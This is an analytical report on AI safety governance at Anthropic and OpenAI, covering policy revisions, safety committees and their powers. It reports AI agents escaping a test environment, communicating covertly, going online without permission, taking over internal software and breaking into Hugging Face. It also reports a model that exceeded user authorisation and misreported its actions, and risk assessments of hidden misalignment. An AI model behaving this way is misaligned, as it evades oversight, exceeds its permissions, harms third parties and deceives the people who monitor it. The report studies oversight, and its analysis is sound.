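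Anthropic also dropped a second rule as the rule was becoming harder to satisfy. Version 2.2 had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which had no such threshold.

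Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so its timing proves little, even if it looks bad. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which served much the same purpose as the safety case the old rule would have required.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if Anthropic couldn't protect a model adequately even with temporary measures, it had to withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was theft, delete it. It also had to pause training any model that was at least as capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) doesn't include these requirements.

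The commitment to pause always included an exception, whose history Williams and Freund trace. In version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. By 2026 that situation was fairly ordinary, so Anthropic could probably have avoided a pause without rewriting the policy, though it would have had to publicly acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

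Version 3.0 still requires a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether either situation applies.

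Anthropic replaced the old rules with a promise of more information. Its new Risk Reports must cover public models and some that only employees use. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, explain why the benefits justify it, and review earlier decisions to use models internally. Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic intends to meet but doesn't treat as binding.

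One goal on the roadmap was to build an automated system that could find ways around the classifiers at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic rewards for doing so through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. That is an achievement for a policy with no penalties, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it.

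Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and it has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each declare that the cuts are that serious.

Less conspicuously, version 3.0 of the RSP stopped guaranteeing that the board and the LTBT receive the evidence on a model before its release. They are now guaranteed only the Risk Reports, which don't follow the release schedule. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to publish an analysis of the risks, but the procedure for informing the board and the LTBT doesn't cover that analysis. Directors may still learn about a major release in other ways.

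### The dispute over the pause commitment

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

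Karnofsky's defence relies more on flaws in the old policy. That policy's higher thresholds would have required protection against hackers working for governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would reach those thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build such protection in time without a pause that might last for years. He argues that a goal nobody thinks they can reach doesn't motivate people the way the jailbreak goal did.

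Karnofsky also confirms that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that thresholds had been crossed. He doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself. His account is unusually good evidence because he worked on the policy every day and it doesn't flatter his employer.

Some people wanted Anthropic to wait and use the exception if it ever had to. Karnofsky replies that dropping the commitment at the last moment would have set a worse example, because other companies would have learned that they could abandon a safety policy as soon as it became inconvenient.

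Williams and Freund set out the critics' case. The commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, whereas few people would react if Anthropic called the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and defended the release anyway. Many readers thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, so they have less reason to trust its new promises. Companies that had copied the RSP might now weaken their own policies without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return.

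Despite this, Williams and Freund came to view version 3.0 more favorably than they had at first. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

The argument was still going on in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine complaints about Anthropic by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, along with Amodei's reply. The list includes version 3.0. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier.

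Karnofsky's case is strong against a rule that forces a pause whenever a model crosses a fixed threshold, but much weaker against giving the board a vote on releases. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could require the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability, with fairly small downsides. A board can consider what rivals are doing and how good the evidence is, so it could approve a release when a pause would achieve nothing. Anthropic has revised the RSP four times since then without adopting the idea.

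### Did the RSO gain discretion or lose a rule to lean on?

On paper, the RSO lost more than he gained. Version 3.0 has no equivalent of his old powers to order a full assessment or limit training just below a threshold. His job description also became narrower. Under version 2.2 he was responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure that the policy worked, whereas now he is responsible for implementing the policy. His only significant new power is to declare a Risk Report too heavily cut, which matters only once Anthropic has a highly capable model.

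Under the pause rule, if the RSO concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, he didn't have to persuade anyone that a delay was worth the money, because the company had already promised one. Now that the rule is gone, he has to ask for a delay. In the models of repeated delegation, asking for a delay also reduces an agent's future influence, and the old rule spared the RSO at least part of that loss.

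On the other hand, a finding of high risk no longer threatens the whole business. The RSO can put one in a Risk Report and then argue for a proportionate response. If Karnofsky is right about the pressure under the old policy, staff should now be less reluctant to make some findings. The RSO can therefore be franker about risk, but he has less power to hold the company back.

How much this matters depends on where the RSO's influence came from. Karnofsky thinks the RSP worked mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew its leaders had publicly backed a goal, and that the threat of a halt added little. But Karnofsky's best example is the work on jailbreaks, which Anthropic did while the threat was still in force. The roadmap is a better test of his view, and so far it has gone reasonably well. Kaplan, as an RSO who is also a co-founder, may not need the rule much either, since Amodei would listen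 to him anyway, but a successor without that standing would need it more.

### Revisions since February 2026

Version 3.1 made small changes, which Anthropic described as mostly clarifications. Anthropic stated that it might pause development or release even where the policy didn't require a pause. It also changed how it collects internal criticism of Risk Reports. Version 3.0 provided for separate internal reviewers to look for weaknesses, while the current text requires only that Anthropic ask for comprehensive internal feedback.

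The LTBT gained the most, because version 3.2 lets it call for outside reviews. It no longer has to depend on what management tells it, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms, it has a better chance of knowing enough to judge a plan for itself. The results may stay private, however, and the LTBT can't use a review to stop a release. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also gives the trustees a place to speak publicly, in a commentary at the end.

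Anthropic has meanwhile kept redefining what counts as a highly capable model. In version 3.0, this was a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model would qualify if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had made progress twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI.

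Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. In version 3.4, Anthropic added the condition that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it had seen before AI began to contribute much.

Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without AI, but AI is keeping it at ninefold. Nine is three squared, so AI has doubled the rate, and Anthropic might have had to declare the threshold crossed under version 3.1. It would not have to under version 3.4, because progress would need to reach 81-fold a year.

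Anthropic had a sensible reason for the stricter definition. The threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration, and progress may stay steady for years if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. But the threshold also determines when outside review can become compulsory and when the two remaining duties to delay can apply, so a stricter definition postpones both.

Version 3.4 also narrowed the group of employees who must receive the complete Risk Report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic wanted to protect sensitive information as the company grew. The rest of the staff still see a version with minimal cuts, but they are less able to notice if something important is missing.

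### Risk Reports, reviews and pauses under the new policy

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the model Mythos 5 and another that Anthropic calls only "Model 2". Much of it concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model has goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model, and that its monitoring would probably limit the harm from milder problems. It lists as one limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument.

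The report also describes a review that takes place before employees start using a new model. The RSP doesn't require this review, so Anthropic could drop it without asking the board.

The board and the LTBT see the internal feedback on each Risk Report, but Anthropic has no duty to publish it. Employees could object strongly to a release without outsiders hearing of it, so a lack of public dissent is weak evidence that no one disagreed.

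Outside reviewers can be more open. Mowshowitz noted in October 2026 that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low. A review like that gives management no reason to reconsider a release, but it could lead to better methods in the next Risk Report, due by February 2027. Anthropic has also pledged to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company.

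Anthropic has delayed releases, but it is hard to credit the delays to a particular safety body. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei named the delay of Mythos as one of several decisions that had cost Anthropic money for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz accepts that such decisions were costly but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to make them.

In November 2026, just before its stock market flotation, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report. That part may have been the threshold for automated research, but this is a guess based on the summary's mention of criticism that Anthropic is racing towards AI that can build itself. If it is right, Anthropic must now get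 outside review of a Risk Report that is heavily redacted.

Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had earlier stopped promising to do this. It chose to pause, whereas in June the US government had forced it to withdraw two models. Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

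The pause supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can hold back without a rule requiring it to. It is weaker evidence about the safety bodies' influence, because the chief executive announced it and may have decided on it without pressure from them. It is also narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as release. Under version 3.4, Amodei and the RSO can end the pause without approval from the board or the LTBT, unless their case for doing so depends largely on what rival companies are releasing.

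## What powers do OpenAI's safety committees have, and when have they used them?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can halt any release. Its chair has testified that it formally asked for a delay twice. When the SSC started in 2024, it could only make recommendations. An earlier committee had trouble even getting to see models in time. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can release most models without anyone else's approval.

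### The Deployment Safety Board

Before the SSC existed, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it. She was testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) counts the episode among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, though he returned within days.

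Campbell didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she worried about the example OpenAI was setting. She thought the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The models of repeated delegation give some support to that worry. If a company skips a review and faces no consequences, the reviewers can expect less say over the next release.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described another case in a video deposition. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. Musk's lawyers claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.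 Murati may have been talking about the same model.

Campbell and Murati had both left the company, and their evidence helped Musk's case. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. But the verdict was about Musk's claims over the charity, so it doesn't settle whether anyone bypassed the board.

If the two accounts are right, one model reached users before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, and Altman wrongly said that another didn't have to go to the board. Nobody had to overrule the board in either case, and a veto wouldn't have helped, because the board can only reject models that someone submits to it.

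### From recommending to delaying

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, shortly after the company began training its next frontier model. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and report to the full board (OpenAI, 2024).

| Date | Members | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees | Can make recommendations to the full board |
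| September 2024 | Four directors, chaired by Zico Kolter and without Altman | Can delay a release, together with the full board |
| October 2025 | Four directors, still chaired by Kolter, who may not sit on the company's board | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | As before |

While Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on the committee, he was helping to oversee himself. He was still a member when OpenAI appointed Kolter to it in August 2024. Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make models safe and robust. A month later, Kolter was chair and Altman had left the committee. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment on Altman's departure.

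The change made the committee more independent but less knowledgeable about the models. The five employees on the original committee included the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment and security, and none of the five was on the new one. They knew the models far better than part-time directors could, but they all worked for Altman, and three of them left those jobs within a year anyway.

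OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the new committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The wording leaves it unclear whether the committee could delay a release alone. The board had set out the committee's exact powers the day before in a written resolution, which OpenAI hasn't published. The committee had reviewed the safety tests and launch criteria for o1, a new reasoning model. OpenAI didn't say whether the review changed anything.

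Under the same arrangements, company leaders would brief the committee on their tests of "major" releases, but OpenAI didn't say who would decide which releases were major. A manager who wanted to avoid the committee could have argued that a particular model didn't need a review, an argument Murati attributed to Altman.

### The agreements with the attorneys general

The SSC's powers gained some legal protection when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have objected. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

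OpenAI kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new for-profit company. The foundation holds about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to KPBS (2025). But it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This power is broader than Anthropic's old commitment to pause, which applied only when a model had crossed a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready.

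The agreement also addresses part of the Deployment Safety Board's problem. The SSC's chair can't be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives any safety information its directors receive. He will therefore probably hear about an important release before it happens, but his right to the directors' information won't help if managers don't inform the directors either.

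Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed the powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel...*, Associated Press). The California agreement likewise describes the power to halt a release as one the committee "has and will continue to have". The bigger change is that OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

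It is less clear whether the SSC could stop a training run or an internal test. The committee oversees safety practices in both the development and deployment of models, but the agreement mentions halting only in connection with releases. The answer may depend on the contract between the nonprofit and the company, which isn't public. This matters in practice because OpenAI's models were in internal testing when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

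### How the Safety Advisory Group fits in

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group one level below the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), checks models and their safeguards against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Management can reject the SAG's advice, and the SSC can then overrule management.

If Altman decided to release a model whose safeguards the SAG had found inadequate, the SSC could still stop the release, but only if it learned of the disagreement in time. Under the 2024 arrangements, the company's leaders brief the SSC, so the people who rejected the SAG's advice might also be the ones describing it. The SSC is also meant to have regular contact with safety staff, which gives a worried employee some chance to speak up. But the California agreement, which sets out the SSC's rights in some detail, doesn't mention the SAG, so it gives the group no right to take a dispute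 to the SSC.

The SAG has experts and sees the evidence early, but it has to persuade management. The SSC can overrule management, but it depends on other people for most of what it knows. The two bodies would be much stronger together if the SAG's findings reached the SSC unedited.

The Preparedness Framework doesn't describe the SSC's current role. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI hadn't updated it since April 2025, so it didn't mention the new corporate structure or the SSC's power to halt a release. The coalition also noted that OpenAI's second, legally binding framework doesn't give the SAG the responsibilities it has under the Preparedness Framework.

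There is no publicly known case of management overruling the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), or of the SAG delaying a release, but outsiders might never hear of one.

### Two formal requests for a delay

In November 2025, Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because the committee's proceedings were confidential. On May 12, 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for information or data before its final review, which had delayed the model as well. He added that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

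Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony from the trial transcript. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

Kolter's account is better evidence than outsiders have about any safety body at Anthropic, where it is hard to tell who caused a delay. As the committee's chair, Kolter knows what it did, and he gave specific facts that other people at OpenAI could contradict. But he also had some reason to make the committee look effective, because he sits on the nonprofit's board and OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission.

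It remains unknown which models the SSC delayed, for how long and why. Kolter did not date the requests for delay in the published testimony, so they may have come before or after the agreements with the attorneys general.

Kolter may have meant the open-weight model that OpenAI delayed in July 2025. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the developer can't take it back if it turns out to be dangerous. Altman wrote that he didn't know how long the extra safety work would take, and OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, said that "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The SSC would have had good reason to ask for more time, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Kolter can't have meant the delays to Astra, because they came about three months after he testified.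 OpenAI doesn't mention the SSC in its account of them.

The smaller delays may be more informative about the committee than the two formal ones, since they suggest that its members read what managers sent them and often found it incomplete. Asking for data is also an easy way to slow a release, because managers can agree to it without admitting that the model is unsafe. However, some of these requests may have been routine, and a late file can delay a launch even when no one has a safety concern.

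The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Managers may have accepted the committee's judgement, or thought the delays too short to contest. They may also have seen no point in resisting a committee that could halt the release. In that case, the SSC's formal power to halt releases influenced managers even though, as far as outsiders know, the committee has only ever asked for delays.

The committee made only two formal requests in about 20 months from September 2024, but managers may have done extra safety work beforehand because they knew what it expected. Kolter's testimony doesn't cover whether they did.

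His account also has only limited bearing on the prediction that objections use up influence, because that prediction is about advisers management can ignore, such as the SAG. The SSC can insist, so it depends less on goodwill. But it still needs managers to be open with it, and they might volunteer less information if it keeps delaying launches.

### Doubts about the committee's independence and staff

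Not For Private Gain found Kolter's testimony encouraging and rated OpenAI as compliant with the commitment on halting releases. But in its September 2026 report, it doubted that the SSC could oversee the company properly, because the committee's members have other jobs and the committee appears to lack staff.

All the committee's members were part-time directors. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the coalition found no sign that any of them worked on overseeing the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. In November 2025, Nathan Calvin, who co-wrote the report, had told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the SSC, particularly if it could hire people.

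Testifying for OpenAI at the trial, Kolter said that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, in teams that cover evaluations, safeguards, alignment and investigations. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It makes sense for the company to employ the safety researchers, since they need to work with its models every day, but their managers are the people the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is supposed to check. It would help the committee to have a few experts whose careers don't depend on the company and who could give a second opinion on test results.

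The SSC has a strong claim to staff support because the California agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the SSC has no staff, this may be because the nonprofit hasn't asked for any. The committee may also have help that outsiders don't know about, since the contract governing this support isn't public.

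The nonprofit's board may not want to press the company very hard, since the two boards are nearly the same. All of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board at the start of September 2026. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run businesses that buy OpenAI's products, as does Adam D'Angelo, one of the SSC's original members.

The overlap has some advantages, since directors on both boards hear about the company's plans early and must put the mission first on safety and security in both roles. But they also spend much of their time on the company's growth, and may find it awkward to halt a launch they had already welcomed as good business.

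The attorneys general had foreseen this problem and required a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to comply and hadn't named anyone when the coalition published its report.

Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, opposed parts of the restructuring, and much of its case rests on what OpenAI hasn't disclosed. A staff or a contract could exist without public evidence of it. OpenAI could easily clear up some of these doubts but has passed up chances to do so. In October 2025, for example, it didn't respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the foundation's independence, KPBS reported.

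### Changes since September 2026

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on the company's board. California's version requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. If "current" refers to October 2025, when OpenAI signed the agreement, Christiano doesn't count, and a director who was serving then would have to leave the company's board. If it refers to the deadline a year later, he does count. The second reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, but the first is also a natural reading.

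If nobody else has joined or left, three of the SSC's five members still sit on OpenAI's board. Part-time membership also remains a problem, because Christiano advises CAISI, the US government's testing body, as well. He has agreed to stay out of all CAISI's model evaluations and its other work on OpenAI.

Christiano brings expertise that the committee lacked after its staff members left in 2024, and he is unlikely to approve releases just to avoid conflict. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. His views may also make it harder for him to get information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people share less with a superior who wants something very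 different and can overrule them. But Christiano observes the company's board meetings, which should make it harder to keep him uninformed.

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, appealed to the SSC and the SAG as two of the bodies responsible for safety. They argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The California agreement doesn't clearly give the SSC a say in such dismissals. But the committee has its own reasons to care whether employees feel free to talk, because it relies on them to tell it what managers leave out.

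Christiano wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is hard to judge by that standard, because the best evidence about how it has used its powers is two pages of transcript from a lawsuit over a different matter.

OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could add to that evidence. The agreements require OpenAI to publish one at least once a year. The Not For Private Gain coalition expected the first soon after its own report, since the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. OpenAI hadn't published it by early September 2026. The coalition asked for an account of when the SSC had delayed releases, what staff it had and how it learned of security incidents. But the agreements require only that the report show progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply without naming either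 of the models that the SSC formally asked it to delay.

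## Did OpenAI's safety staff gain or lose say after the 2026 security incident?

OpenAI's safety staff gained some say over training and releases in the summer of 2026, but lost some job security that autumn. After its models hacked into another company in July, OpenAI delayed one model, cancelled the release of another, and told staff to pause a suspicious test unless they could show it was a false alarm. It is unclear who made the two release decisions, or on whose advice. Around October 1, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers.

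OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that AI agents had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measured hacking skills, so OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release.

### Who could have stopped the tests

OpenAI's August technical report describes several early warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test. On-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over some internal software. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on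 July 7. Four days later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

There is no sign that a safety body asked for a halt or that a manager refused one. The people best placed to stop the test in June looked into it and let it continue. So if the safety bodies gained influence after the incident, it was not because management had ignored good advice from them.

The leaders who handled the July 5 outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant, although an OpenAI team had seen it nearly six weeks earlier. It is unclear whether that team reported it to anyone. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have" triggered one.

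Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee with the most formal authority, had heard about any of these earlier failures. Even if it had, it may not have had the power to stop an internal test. The on-call staff could have stopped the test but had no clear rule for when to do so.

OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20 and acted quickly. It blocked the hacking test that day and had stopped all training and use of the research model by July 25. By then, Hugging Face had already contained the attack and announced it publicly.

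### What OpenAI asked the SSC to do afterwards

The SSC oversaw OpenAI's review of the incident. OpenAI also regularly briefed the SSC on the emergency security controls, which were slowing research. It promised to go over the findings with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) when the review ended.

Being briefed is the lowest level of influence a safety body can have. Overseeing a review could give the committee much more, particularly if it could choose the investigators or send back a draft it found too gentle. OpenAI hasn't described what the oversight involved. In the technical report, it wrote that the investigation and the repairs had gone through its "established safety governance processes", and described in general terms what the SAG and the SSC do. It didn't mention any findings or recommendations by either body.

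The SSC was also a slightly awkward choice of overseer, because its job is to oversee how safely OpenAI develops its models. A thorough review would have covered whether the committee itself should have noticed the problem. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check the technical facts, and METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to study why the models had behaved as they did. But as OpenAI described their work, it didn't cover the company's governance.

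### A duty to pause suspicious tests

The clearest gain for OpenAI's staff was a new rule about alerts, which OpenAI announced on August 18. The most serious alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The on-call staff would now need a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it as in June. If this rule had applied on June 27 and the alert had counted as serious enough, they should have paused the test, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

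The rule protects staff much as Anthropic's old commitment to pause protected its Responsible Scaling Officer. An engineer who stops an expensive test is following instructions, so she doesn't have to use up goodwill to do it. OpenAI is also devoting substantial computing power to monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the amount needed to run the monitored models.

However, the rule covers training and testing, not releases, and OpenAI decides which alerts are serious enough to trigger it. In late August, the company was still working on clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve a restart. Restart approval matters as much as the power to stop, because in July OpenAI took the compromised software offline but had the tests running again two days later, and the people who approved the restart didn't understand what had gone wrong.

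Staff may not keep this power for long. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut down a run automatically. That would be faster and spare employees a difficult decision, but it would shift influence from the people on call to whoever sets the alert thresholds.

### The delay to Astra

OpenAI's Astra model had no part in the incident, but it raised a similar worry. On August 6, OpenAI concluded from new test results and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security standards. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

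| Decision | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, after the incident | OpenAI tightened the security of its training systems and extended its monitoring |
| Hold on the largest planned training run | Until August 28 | OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Delay to Astra's release | Unknown, but 27 days passed between the August 7 announcement and the release on September 3 | OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough |

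OpenAI never published an original release date, so the length of the delay is unknown. It also hasn't said who made these decisions. Its posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1 mention neither the SAG nor the SSC. The SAG probably played some part in the outcome, because reviewing such evidence is its job under the Preparedness Framework. There is less reason to think the SSC did anything beyond its usual review.

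A written rule may have mattered more than either body. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes the slowdown as required by the framework. If so, the people who made the finding didn't have to argue separately for a delay. But they still had to make a finding they knew would be expensive, a situation Anthropic's staff had found uncomfortable under their company's old policy.

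However, the existing version of the framework doesn't set out which safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI had planned to update it before any model became Critical. Not For Private Gain pointed out that it hadn't done so, and accused the company of improvising. OpenAI was therefore writing the standard while trying to meet it. This may have given the safety staff who drafted the new requirements unusual influence over them, but it also left the SAG and the SSC without an agreed standard to hold management to. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough in the same post, two days before the release.

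OpenAI had evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tried to get around the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for harmful hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the incident, in which a model given very hard tasks could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes much of the improvement to long-running research, so the delay can't account for all of it.

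OpenAI probably gave up a lot by delaying GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also couldn't count on its main rival to wait, because Anthropic had just insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The US government had forced a delay with GPT-5.6, but it doesn't seem to have forced this one. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans.

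But after July, management had its own reasons to be careful. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A second break-in, by a model OpenAI had already described as possibly Critical, would have been very hard to defend.

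This makes it hard to tell how much influence the safety staff gained. If the incident made OpenAI's managers think more like the safety staff, they would have accepted more of the staff's advice even if the staff had gained no new power. Such influence is real, but it lasts only as long as managers stay worried.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and the other of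 whether it accurately reported what it had done.

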